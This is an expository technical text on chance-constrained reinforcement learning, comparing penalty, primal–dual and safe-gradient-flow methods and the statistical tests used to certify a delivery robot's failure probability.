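Once a training algorithm has estimated the failure probability p and its gradient, it needs a rule for combining these estimates with the gradient of the return. Such rules differ in what the designer must choose in advance and in which policies their guarantees cover.

### Fixed and increasing penalties

The simplest rule keeps the penalty weight λ at a guessed value. Peng, Mu and colleagues show in *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* how sensitive the result can be to that guess. Their simulated car earns reward for driving fast and close behind another car, but has to keep a gap of more than 2 m for 80 steps (8 seconds). Only 0.18% of drives were safe with a weight of 10, but all were safe with a weight of 20. The simulation lets the car drive through the one in front, and the reward keeps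 growing as the gap turns negative, so a penalty slightly too small to prevent this has almost no effect.

They also tested a penalty that depends on the measured p. When p is above δ, each update includes a push towards fewer unsafe steps, with strength b × (p − δ). When p is at or below δ, the push is zero. The factor b starts at 1,000 and grows by 1% per update, up to a maximum of 10,000. The comparison below includes a method that adjusts λ during training but constrains the union-bound cost instead of p.

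| Method | 90% safe drives required: safe, reward | 99.9% required: safe, reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 0.18%, 196.10 | 0.18%, 196.10 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 20 | 100%, 43.07 | 100%, 43.07 |
| Increasing penalty | 90.28%, 50.17 | 99.88%, 44.04 |
| Adjusted λ on the union-bound cost | 99.72%, 31.84 | 99.43%, 29.89 |

The last method was far too cautious at the 90% level and not safe enough at the 99.9% level. Its low reward is due partly to the union bound and partly to learning only from samples, whereas the penalty methods could differentiate through a model of the two cars.

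At the 99.9% level, the fixed weight of 20 earned 2% less reward than the increasing penalty, and at the 90% level it earned 14% less. When the limit is strict, a policy that never fails may perform almost as well as one that fails as often as the limit allows. A designer can then raise a fixed penalty until failures disappear and lose little reward if the penalty is higher than necessary.

### Adjusting λ after each episode

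The primal–dual method alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ. In the version by Chen and colleagues, the second update needs only the latest episode. With F = 1 for a failed episode, F = 0 for a safe one and a step size η, it is

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (F − δ))

At δ = 0.001, a failure raises λ by 0.999 × η and a safe delivery lowers it by 0.001 × η. One failure therefore raises λ as much as 999 safe deliveries lower it. The ratio was only 19 to 1 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which used a limit of 5%.

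This makes the step size hard to choose. In the earlier example, the fast policy has p = 0.005, the careful one has p = 0.0008, and the careful policy scores higher once λ exceeds about 24. With η = 0.002, the value Chen and colleagues used in their navigation task, the fast policy would raise λ by an average of 0.000008 per delivery, so λ would take 3 million deliveries to rise from 0 to 24. With η = 2, it would take only 3,000. But each failure would then raise λ by about 2, so five unlucky failures would raise it by about 10, and the careful policy would need about 25,000 deliveries to undo that increase.

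Chen and colleagues prove that the average failure probability of the policies produced during training ends up at or below δ. Failures beyond the permitted rate increase λ, so the excess can keep accumulating only if λ grows without limit. After k updates from λ = 0, the average p exceeds δ by at most the expected value of λ / (ηk). With λ = 24 and η = 0.002, the bound takes 120 million updates to fall to 0.0001.

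They also prove that the average return comes within η(1 − δ)²/2 + ε of the best possible. With η = 0.002, the first term is about 0.001. With η = 2, it is about 1, or a tenth of the robot's return, so adjusting λ faster weakens the guarantee on return.

The error ε comes from the main assumption that, before each update of λ, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best one for the current λ. In effect, every update requires a complete and successful training run. Chen and colleagues took a single gradient step instead in their experiments, so the theorems do not cover those experiments.

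Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee does not apply to the final policy. In the example, λ stays near 24 and training switches between the two policies. For p to average 0.001, the fast policy must appear in about one update in 21. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment therefore has about a 5% chance of deploying a policy that fails five times as often as the limit allows. The designer could instead save all the policies and draw one at random before each delivery, which would give the average p, or test the saved policies individually and keep one that meets the limit.

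### Treating λ as a control problem

*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) compares choosing λ to feedback control. A thermostat sets the heating based on the difference between the measured temperature and the target. Here λ corresponds to the heating, and the error is the measured p minus δ.

Proportional control sets the penalty from the current error alone, λ = K × (p − δ), where p is the failure probability and δ is the limit. It leaves a permanent error, because the penalty disappears when p reaches δ. If keeping the robot on its careful policy requires λ = 24, then with K = 80, p would have to stay 0.3 above δ. Reducing that excess to 0.0001 would require K = 240,000, and one extra failure in 4,096 simulated deliveries would then change λ by about 59.

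The primal–dual method is integral control, because λ depends on the sum of past errors. It removes the permanent error but reacts late, so λ tends to overshoot and oscillate. The overshoot is worst when the limit is strict. Suppose the limit is 0.001 and training starts with a policy that fails half the time. Each update adds 0.499 to the sum, so ten updates add about 5. An update without failures subtracts only 0.001, so it takes about 5,000 of them to remove that excess, and the policy stays overcautious in the meantime.

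Peng and colleagues combine the two forms of control and limit the build-up. In their car-following test, the sum ignores errors above 0.2, counts those between 0.05 and 0.2 at 30%, and counts smaller errors in full. They also divide the policy's step size by 1 + λ so a large penalty does not cause a large jump in θ. This prevents most of the initial build-up, but λ still falls slowly if a series of smaller errors has raised it too far. Li, Ruan and Geng's tilted update addresses the same imbalance by changing how fast λ rises and falls.

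The test again required a gap of more than 2 m, now over 40 steps, with failure limits of 10% and 0.1%, the second being the delivery robot's own limit. The combined method met both limits. Proportional control broke both with K = 12 and K = 80, and oscillated with K = 80. Integral control roughly met both limits but earned less reward, and oscillated at the 10% limit. In a separate comparison that started from unsafe policies and used the 0.1% limit, the combined method without the limit on build-up became completely safe and then stayed overcautious.

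The evidence at the 0.1% limit is weaker than it looks. Each update estimated the failure probability from 4,096 simulated drives, and a policy exactly at the limit would fail about four of them. A policy that fails twice as often as permitted would still have four or fewer failures in 9% of such batches. At the 10% limit, Peng and colleagues tried 13 combinations of settings, and six had an average failure probability above the limit, by up to 1.8 percentage points. They describe the method as relatively insensitive to its settings, which is reasonable at 10%, but an excess of 1.8 percentage points would be 18 times the 0.1% limit.

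The method also needs a differentiable model of the environment. The algorithm replaces the pass/fail outcome of each step with a steep smooth curve, multiplies the values over all steps, and differentiates the product with respect to θ through the model's equations for each simulated drive. It reached the required safety in about 250 updates, at least five times faster than a version without the model. But the curve was so steep that only drives whose gap came within about a centimetre of 2 m had much effect on the gradient. A model for the delivery robot would also need equations for how pedestrians and cyclists move.

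Peng and colleagues tested the approach on a real wheeled robot that had to avoid a moving obstacle, after training it for a 99% chance of keeping its distance over 25 steps. They call their model of its motion naive and inaccurate, and chose the amount of randomness from experience. The robot got past the obstacle in all five scenarios, including two in which they steered the obstacle to block or hit it. They report that it kept the specified distance most of the time, but any moment closer than that counts as a failure, and five runs are too few to establish a 1% failure rate.

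### Safe gradient flow

Primal–dual training may pass through many unsafe policies before λ is high enough. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés developed a method intended to keep every policy within its constraint, so the designer can stop training at any time. They first applied it to expected costs. In 2026, Mestres and colleagues extended a later version, robust safe gradient flow, to joint chance constraints.

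At each update, the algorithm solves a small optimization problem. It looks for the direction ξ closest to the gradient of the return that satisfies

α × (p − δ) + ∇p · ξ + (β/2) × |ξ|² ≤ 0

It then moves θ by h × ξ, where h is the step size. The constants α and β are positive. The term ∇p · ξ predicts how p will change. If p is below δ, the first term is negative and p may rise a little. If p is above δ, the update has to reduce p. The last term is a safety margin for long steps, where the prediction is less accurate.

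If the gradient of p changes gradually enough with θ and the step size is small enough, then with exact estimates

new (p − δ) ≤ (1 − αh) × old (p − δ)

Suppose αh = 0.1 and the limit on the failure probability p is 0.001. A policy with p = 0.0008 is 0.0002 below the limit, and one update can use up at most a tenth of that margin, so the next policy has p ≤ 0.00082. p never exceeds 0.001, however many updates follow. A policy that starts at p = 0.005 is 0.004 over the limit. Each update removes at least a tenth of the remaining excess, so at most about 0.00004 is left after 44 updates.

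The solution has a simple formula:

ξ = (∇return − u × ∇p) / (1 + β × u)

u serves the same purpose as λ, but the algorithm recalculates it from the current estimates each time, so u needs no starting value and cannot build up over time. If no direction can satisfy the condition, the algorithm ignores the return and takes a step that reduces p.

The lack of memory is a drawback when failures are rare. After a batch without failures, the condition limits only the length of the step, and the algorithm updates the policy to increase the return, even if earlier batches contained failures. A Lagrange multiplier λ would still reflect those failures.

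The 2025 experiments compared the method with others on two simulated navigation tasks, using 100 or 200 episodes per update. The table shows the share of all policies during training that appeared to satisfy the constraint, and the average return over the last 100 updates, where values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Point moving freely: within constraint, return | Wheeled robot: within constraint, return |
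|---|---|---|
| Primal–dual, λ starts at 0 | 26.68%, −52.99 | 2.17%, −60.54 |
| Primal–dual, λ starts at 4 | 85.37%, −55.53 | 83.28%, −60.66 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 99.88%, −41.33 | 99.72%, −61.52 |
| Safe gradient flow | 99.96%, −39.95 | 99.83%, −48.01 |

The primal–dual method's results may be partly due to poor tuning. Its step size for the policy was 0.001, while safe gradient flow used up to 0.5 in the first task and 0.1 in the second. Constrained policy optimization was nearly as safe as safe gradient flow in both tasks. In theory, its exact update also keeps every policy within the constraint, but the practical version uses approximations that can lead to violations.

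A policy "within constraint" can also still collide often. The constraint was a surrogate that allowed an average cost of 0.01 per step in the first task. Over 50 steps, this guarantees only that p is at most about 0.5, and discounting weakens the guarantee further. The second task allowed an average cost of 0.05 per step, which guarantees nothing about p.

*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) lets the algorithm reuse episodes from other policies, including earlier ones. This would be valuable when it takes a thousand deliveries to find each failure.

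### How many episodes the guarantee requires

The guarantee is weaker when the updates use estimates instead of exact values. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy meets the limit, then with high probability p stays below δ plus a margin throughout a given number of updates. The margin includes any bias in the estimates and a permitted sampling error. A designer who wants to meet the original limit can subtract the margin from δ before training. For the robot, a margin of 0.0005 would lower the training limit from 0.001 to 0.0005.

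The number of episodes per update has to satisfy a condition for the estimate of p and a similar one for its gradient. For a permitted error of 0.0005 and 99% confidence per update, the first condition is

N ≥ 2 × ln(4/0.01) / 0.0005² ≈ 48 million episodes

The formula does not account for how rare failures are, so it gives a much larger N than is needed to estimate a small p. Still, the guarantee applies only when N is this large.

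The number of episodes required by the second condition grows with the number of parameters. With 100,000 parameters, and each component of the gradient estimate bounded by 1, achieving the same error and confidence would require about 14 trillion episodes per update.

The confidence also applies to each update separately. Over 100 updates, the 1% chances of error add up to 100%, which leaves no guarantee for the updates taken together. For 99% confidence over 6,000 updates, the condition for p alone rises to about 118 million episodes per update. Raising the confidence requires fewer extra episodes than improving the precision, since halving the permitted error quadruples the number of episodes.

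### The humanoid and drone experiments

In simulation, Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly between targets while avoiding obstacles. They combined safe gradient flow with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. If PPO's proposed step satisfies the safety condition, their algorithm takes it. Otherwise, it uses one based on the formula for ξ.

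Because the pass/fail constraint "tends to stall learning", training used a smoothed version of the union-bound cost. Each unsafe step adds almost 1 to this cost, and each safe step subtracts a small amount that grows with the distance from the unsafe region. For the humanoid, that amount is at most 0.0002, so offsetting one unsafe step takes at least about 5,000 safe steps, or ten full episodes.

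The nominal failure limits were 10% for the humanoid and 5% for the drone. Discounting weakens both limits. Over the humanoid's 500 steps, it weakens the limit by a factor of about 30, so the nominal 10% becomes a bound of 300%.

The squatting task had the widest comparison, with five training runs per method. The robot had to keep its base at least 0.4 m above the ground.

- Ordinary PPO, trained on the same reward without a safety term, violated the height limit.
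- Constrained policy optimization did worse than safe gradient flow on both safety and reward.
- PPO with an adjustable λ earned about the same reward but was less safe.
- PPO with a well-tuned fixed penalty did about as well.

For walking and crawling, safe gradient flow was compared only with ordinary PPO, which violated the constraints more often. For the drone, the baseline had safety penalties in its reward. Safe gradient flow achieved a comparable return with fewer violations, and increasing the penalties made the baseline's training unstable. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the baseline.

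The policies then ran on the physical robots without further training. The drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed within its arena. These demonstrations show transfer from simulation but do not measure a failure rate.

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not meet the conditions on sample size and step size. Each update used the equivalent of only 130 to 200 full episodes, made up of segments lasting less than a second. Several standard techniques in the implementation also introduce bias of unknown size.

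The settings weaken the guarantee further. For the humanoid, α was 0.00002 and h was 0.5, so each update had to remove only one part in 100,000 of any excess cost. Over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting run, that adds up to about 6%. The policies improved far more. A likely reason is that, with such a small α, almost any step has to reduce the predicted cost by at least half the squared length of ξ. The experiments therefore support the update rule as a practical method, but they do not test its guarantee.

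### Safety during training and safety of the final policy

Keeping every policy within the limit matters most when training takes place in the real world, but failures can still add up over many episodes. If the delivery robot trained for 6,000 updates with 1,000 real deliveries each, and every policy had p = 0.001, it would enter the road in about 6,000 deliveries. That training programme would probably be unacceptable, even though each policy met the designer's limit.

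The method also works best when it starts from a safe policy, which may be hard to find. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés could not easily construct one for their wheeled robot, other than standing still, so they started from random parameters and relied on the algorithm to recover.

In a simulator, unsafe policies do no harm and can help, because their more frequent failures give the algorithm more data for learning to avoid failure. Keeping every policy's failure probability below 0.001 from the start would remove much of that data.

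For a designer training the delivery robot in simulation, the final policy therefore matters more than the intermediate ones. An adjustable λ with a cap on its early build-up is a sensible starting point. The designer can save policies during training and choose among them afterwards, preferably by testing them on new deliveries, because the training batches are too small to determine which policies meet the limit. If the safest policies lose only a few per cent of the return, as in the car-following task, fine-tuning λ is hardly worth the effort.

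## Testing whether the trained policy meets the failure limit

Suppose training has produced 20 saved versions of the delivery robot's policy, called checkpoints, and every one of them fails in 0.2% of deliveries, twice the limit. The designer runs each on 1,000 simulated deliveries and keeps the one with the fewest failures. Each checkpoint has a 13.5% chance of having no failures in its 1,000 deliveries (0.998^1000), so there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 20 has none. The designer will then pick a checkpoint that seems never to fail, although it is no safer than the other 19.

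The failure rate measured during training is misleading in the same way, because training favours policies that looked safe on the training episodes, and some of them looked safe by luck. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes this problem for a program that predicts the aptitude of job applicants. With little data, the program can show no discrimination on the training examples and still discriminate strongly among new applicants.

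Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often such selection goes wrong. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a machine learning program, and the system scored every change on the same 2,000 examples. When the system adopted whichever change scored best, about 19% of the adopted changes did not improve performance on separate data. With 10,000 examples, the share was still about 17%.

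The remedy is to test the chosen policy on episodes that played no part in training or selection. *SafeBranch* (2026), which trains agents to act safely in simulated environments, instead uses the same 32 tasks to choose each method's checkpoint and to report its safety. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses a checkpoint on ten episodes and then evaluates it on 1,000. This is much better, but even 1,000 episodes without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 0.3%.

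### The fresh-episode test

A policy with failure probability p completes N independent episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability is below 5% when p is above 0.001 and N is 2,995, so 2,995 fresh deliveries without a failure support p ≤ 0.001 at 95% confidence. The confidence level means that a policy exceeding the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a policy that passed is safe, which also depends on what share of the tested policies were unsafe.

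*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the general version of this test that allows for some failures, to check policies whose inner workings the buyer cannot see. The bound is the value of p at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is exactly 5%. The policy passes if the bound is at or below the limit.

Passing is harder than meeting the limit. A policy with p = 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 deliveries without a failure. Even with p = 0.0001 the chance is 74%. A longer test that tolerates some failures is fairer to good policies and just as strict with bad ones:

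| Failures allowed | Deliveries needed | Chance of passing if p = 0.0005 | Chance of passing if p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% | over 99% |
| 22 | 31,500 | 95% | over 99% |

The training target therefore has to be below δ, by an amount that depends on the test. To have a 90% chance of passing, the policy needs p of about 0.000035 for the shortest test, while p = 0.0005 is enough for the longest. In a simulator the longer test is usually better, since 31,500 deliveries take only about 3 million steps, while a stricter training target reduces return on every delivery the robot makes. On real pavements, one robot making 40 deliveries a day would need more than two years to complete the longer test.

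A policy that fails the test may still meet the limit, because failing only means that the evidence was too weak to show that it does. The designer can run a longer test if the plan allowed for one.

The designer has to fix that plan in advance. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) recommends writing down the number of episodes and the rule for choosing starting conditions before running anything, and warns against continuing until enough results look good. If the designer restarts the count after every failure and waits for 2,995 safe deliveries in a row, a policy that fails at twice the limit will reach that streak after about 200,000 deliveries on average, which a simulator can run easily.

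The episodes also have to be independent and come from the same distribution. Three thousand deliveries that share ten street layouts provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent ones, because they can miss a dangerous layout that isn't among the ten. For this reason, GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a new random state before each episode.

The test also doesn't measure whether the robot does its job, so a robot that never leaves the depot passes every time. GS and colleagues count an unfinished task as a failure too. In one of their navigation tasks, a policy broke the safety budget in 2.0% of episodes but failed in 7.8% once they included episodes in which it did not reach the goal.

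### Testing several checkpoints

If the designer tests 20 checkpoints and accepts any that passes, there are 20 chances to accept a bad one. The Bonferroni correction, which is the union bound again, divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the checkpoints. Each one then has to pass at 99.75% confidence, which takes 5,989 deliveries without a failure, or about 120,000 deliveries for all 20. The correction holds even if all the checkpoints are tested on the same simulated deliveries.

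Choosing one checkpoint on other data and testing only that one requires fewer test deliveries. As Sun and colleagues note, a single candidate needs no correction for selection, so 2,995 deliveries are again enough. However, the test is wasted if the chosen checkpoint is a poor one.

Retraining after a failed test and testing again also raises the chance that a policy passes by luck. If every new policy has p = 0.001, each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance of at least one pass in 14 attempts is over 50%. The designer can instead divide the 5% among all future attempts. Sun and colleagues use shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than 1. With those shares, the first three attempts would need about 3,700, 4,800 and 5,500 deliveries without a failure.

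All this assumes that each attempt is tested on new episodes. If the designer reuses a fixed set, such as a library of recorded street scenes, and changes the training in response to the results, then later policies depend on the test set. An ordinary Bonferroni correction does not account for this dependence. Sun and colleagues tell the training process only whether each candidate passed, and divide the permitted error among all the sequences of decisions that could have led to the current candidate. In their experiments, neither this method nor the Bonferroni correction produced false improvements, but on 2,000 examples the Bonferroni correction approved so few changes that the final improvement was only a third as large as with their method. For a simulated robot, it is simpler to generate new episodes with new random seeds.

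### One set of samples for many policies

Lu and Yi's model-based method estimates once how the environment behaves, then uses those estimates to check any number of policies. It applies to problems with finitely many states and actions.

Failure again means a total discounted cost above a threshold d, so the state includes the remaining budget. Each step subtracts its discounted cost, and the episode fails if the budget drops below zero. If a single unsafe step is enough for failure, the budget needs only two values and becomes the bit b that Schmid and colleagues use. Write q(s, b, t) for the probability that the episode will fail, given state s and remaining budget b at step t. If the policy takes action a there, then

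q(s, b, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′, b′, t + 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and b′ is the budget left after the step. At the end of the episode q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from there gives the policy's failure probability at the start.

To keep the calculation finite, Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and every cost up. They also stop the calculation once the remaining discounted costs are negligible, and set aside part of the budget to cover those costs. Each of these choices can only overstate the risk.

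The transition probabilities P are unknown, so the method replaces them with pessimistic ones:

1. Draw n next states for every pair of a state and an action, and record how often each next state occurs.
2. For every pair, form the set of all transition probabilities that are reasonably consistent with those frequencies.
3. Run the recursion backwards, each time using the probabilities in the set that make q largest.
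4. Among the policies whose pessimistic failure probability is at most δ − 0.75ρ, where ρ is a safety margin, return the one with the highest estimated return. If there is none, return "UNRESOLVED".

With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, the true probabilities lie in all of the sets at once. When they do, Step 3 overestimates the failure probability of every policy. The sets describe the environment, not a particular policy, so the guarantee also covers a policy that the algorithm picked after looking at the samples. It needs no correction for the number of policies, which may be very large.

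### How many samples this takes

Lu and Yi prove that the total number of sampled transitions the method needs is, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

|S| × |A| × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and γ is the discount factor. The first term pays for estimating the return to within ε, and the second for checking safety with margin ρ. The policy it returns meets the original limit. Apart from any planning error, its return is within ε of the best policy that stays a margin ρ below the limit in the rounded problem. The earlier guarantee by Yi, Lu and Wu grew with the square of the number of states.

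They also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that in the worst case no method that learns from sampled transitions can use fewer of them, apart from the same factors. In their hard cases, each state has one slightly safer action, and the learner has to find it in nearly every state. These cases have a failure limit of about 0.22, so they do not show that a limit of 0.001 also requires a number of samples proportional to 1/ρ².

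The method itself needs a very large number of samples when the limit is strict. Suppose the robot's problem had 880 state–action pairs, like Lu and Yi's power-grid problem, and no sampled transition on its usual route led into the road. The sets must still allow for some chance of entering the road, because a rare event may not have appeared in the samples. With 5,000 samples per pair and Lu and Yi's settings, this allowance is 0.7% per step, which gives a pessimistic failure probability of about one half over 100 steps, even for a policy that never fails. Getting this probability below 0.001 would take more than 5 million samples per pair, or about 5 billion in total, unless the designer could rule out some transitions as physically impossible.

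The guarantee requires that the designer can sample a next state from any state and action, and knows the rewards, the costs, and an upper limit on the number of possible next states for each state-action pair. The policies must be deterministic and come from a class fixed in advance, and at least one of them must have the required margin. The method also needs a planner that can find the best policy that passes the pessimistic check. Lu and Yi show that exact planning of this kind is NP-hard even when the transitions are known and deterministic, because choosing which rewards to collect within a cost budget is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit.

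### The power-grid experiment

Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated version of a standard test network with 14 connection points, with a battery added at one of them. The state records the battery's charge, the time of day and the level of demand. The battery can charge at either of two speeds, discharge at either of two speeds, or do nothing. An episode fails if the discounted total of line overloads exceeds 0.30, and the failure limit is 0.15. There were 145 candidate policies, nearly all simple rules such as discharging when demand and charge are both high.

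The comparison method limits the expected overload to 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, which ensures that the failure limit is met, by Markov's inequality. It uses the same samples and the same kind of pessimistic sets, and can also choose between policies at random before each episode. When the transition probabilities are known, the best chance-constrained policy has a return of 4.46376, and the best mixture of policies under the expected-overload limit has a return of 4.45525.

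The chance-constrained method found no policy with up to 1,000 samples per state–action pair. With 1,500, it found a policy in 59 of 60 trials, with a return of 4.45213. With 5,000, or 4.4 million transitions in total, it found the best policy in all 60 trials. The expected-cost method found no policy with up to 10,000 samples per pair. Its average return was 4.45271 with 20,000 samples and 4.45489 with a million, which was still just short of its own optimum.

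All 599 policies that the chance-constrained method returned met the limit. The method needed far fewer samples, but its gain in return was only 0.2%. The experiment is good evidence that the expected-cost surrogate can be harder to certify as well as more conservative. It doesn't show how the method would perform at a limit 150 times stricter, or with a neural network in place of 145 simple rules.

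### A policy-gradient version that can decline to answer

Lu and Yi's other method, the policy gradient that used 168 million episodes on a problem with eight decision states, does not estimate transition probabilities. It trains against a tightened limit of δ − 2ρ, randomly picks one of the policies produced during training, and tests it on fresh episodes. It accepts the policy if the measured failure rate plus ρ/2 is at most δ, and otherwise returns "UNRESOLVED".

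The theory of the training phase assumes smooth objectives, a starting policy that already meets the tightened limit, and further conditions that would be hard to verify for a neural network. Even under these assumptions, it shows only that the policy is, on average, close to a point where small changes bring no improvement, not that the policy will pass the fresh test. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on these assumptions because it comes from that test.

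In the experiment, δ was 0.13 and ρ was 0.0035. The randomly drawn policy was the one after update 59,611 of 250,000. Its return was 4.30, compared with 4.36 for the final policy. The drawn policy failed in 12.62% of 602,267 new episodes. Adding the margin gave 12.79%, which is below δ, so the method accepted the policy. A designer who cares more about return than about the training theorem could test the final policy instead and get an equally good safety guarantee.

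### Hoeffding and binomial bounds

The number of test episodes comes from the formula

N = 2 × ln(2m/ζ) / ρ²

where m is the number of constraints and ζ the permitted probability of error. For the robot, take one constraint, ζ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.0005. The formula then asks for about 30 million deliveries. In return, a policy with p above 0.001 has at most a 5% chance of passing, and one with p at or below 0.0005 has at least a 95% chance. The binomial test that allows 22 failures in 31,500 deliveries separates the same two values equally well, with about 940 times fewer deliveries.

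Lu and Yi's formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that each outcome lies between 0 and 1, so it has to hold even at p = 0.5, where the variance of a pass/fail outcome is 0.25. At p = 0.001 the variance is about 0.001. Over 31,500 deliveries, the standard error of the measured rate is therefore 0.00018, compared with 0.0028 at p = 0.5. The smaller variance accounts for a factor of about 340. The remaining factor of just under 3 arises because Hoeffding's inequality is somewhat loose even at p = 0.5.

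The binomial test's advantage over Hoeffding's inequality grows as the limit δ gets stricter. To distinguish a policy with failure probability δ/2 from one with failure probability δ, the binomial test needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/δ, while Hoeffding's inequality needs a number proportional to 1/δ². In Lu and Yi's test at δ = 0.13, a binomial test would have needed about 99,000 episodes, about a sixth as many as they used. Hoeffding's inequality is a reasonable choice at that limit, but at δ = 0.001 it requires far more episodes than necessary.

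The formula also works poorly with the tightened training limit, δ − 2ρ. With δ = 0.001 and ρ = 0.0005, that limit is zero, so training would have to aim for no failures. Halving ρ raises the limit to 0.0005 but increases the test to about 118 million deliveries.

The binomial test applies only to pass/fail outcomes with equal weight, so it can't be used with importance sampling, which gives episodes different weights. Bernstein's inequality, which Sun and colleagues apply to scores other than pass/fail, uses the variance as well as the range. For the robot's unweighted deliveries it would need about 100,000 episodes, three times as many as the binomial test but far fewer than 30 million.

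Expected return is harder to bound than the probability of failure, because returns may span a huge range. GS and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to the average return over 10,000 episodes. For one navigation policy with an average return of 21.7, the resulting lower bound on expected return was −278. The bound is valid but too loose to help anyone decide whether to buy the policy.

### Scenario optimization

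Scenario optimization is meant to make a separate test unnecessary. The designer samples scenarios, such as weather and pedestrian movements, finds the best solution that is safe in all of them, and relies on a theorem that bounds the solution's failure probability in new scenarios. For convex problems, the number of scenarios needed is roughly the number of adjustable parameters divided by δ. A solution with more parameters can more easily fit the sampled scenarios without being safe in others.

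A small network with 100,000 parameters would need about 100 million scenarios at δ = 0.001. Even then the theorem would not apply, because training a neural network is not a convex problem. Later versions of the theorem count only the scenarios that determine the solution, which reduces the number required when there are few of them. The fresh-episode test needs 2,995 deliveries regardless of how many parameters the policy has.

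### When deployment differs from the test

The guarantees from these tests apply only to episodes drawn from the test distribution. GS and colleagues show that they may be of little use elsewhere. They trained a navigation policy under a limit on expected cost, and it comfortably passed a test against a failure limit of 5%. They then added random noise to its sensor readings and actions, scaled to the range of each, and ran 10,000 episodes for each combination.

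| Sensor noise | Action noise | Episodes with any failure | Episodes over the safety budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| None | 10% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 5% | None | 38.9% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 68.2% | 15.1% |

In most of the additional failures, the policy did not reach the goal, but violations of the safety budget also rose sevenfold. Noise in the sensors greatly harmed the policy's performance, while noise in the actions made almost no difference. Few people would have predicted this from the policy's results without noise. Vincent and colleagues say that people often misjudge which changes will harm a policy, and they recommend testing it directly in the new conditions.

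GS and colleagues repeat the test over a grid of noise levels, with a Bonferroni correction, and approve the policy only for the levels at which it passes. This is useful when the designer can name the likely differences in advance, but it gives no guarantee for kinds of disturbance missing from the grid.

Even small gaps of this kind can put a policy over a strict limit. Suppose the robot passes its test in simulation with p = 0.0005, but 0.2% of real deliveries involve something the simulator lacks, such as a street market that blocks the pavement, and the robot always fails there. Its real failure probability is then about 0.0025. To certify p ≤ 0.001 from simulation alone, the designer would have to know that such situations make up less than 0.1% of deliveries.

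Real deliveries can provide some of the missing evidence. A fleet of 100 robots completes 4,000 a day, more than the shortest test requires. But deliveries on one day share the same weather, season and roadworks, so they are not independent samples of a year's work, and a June day without failures is little evidence of how often the robots fail on ice.
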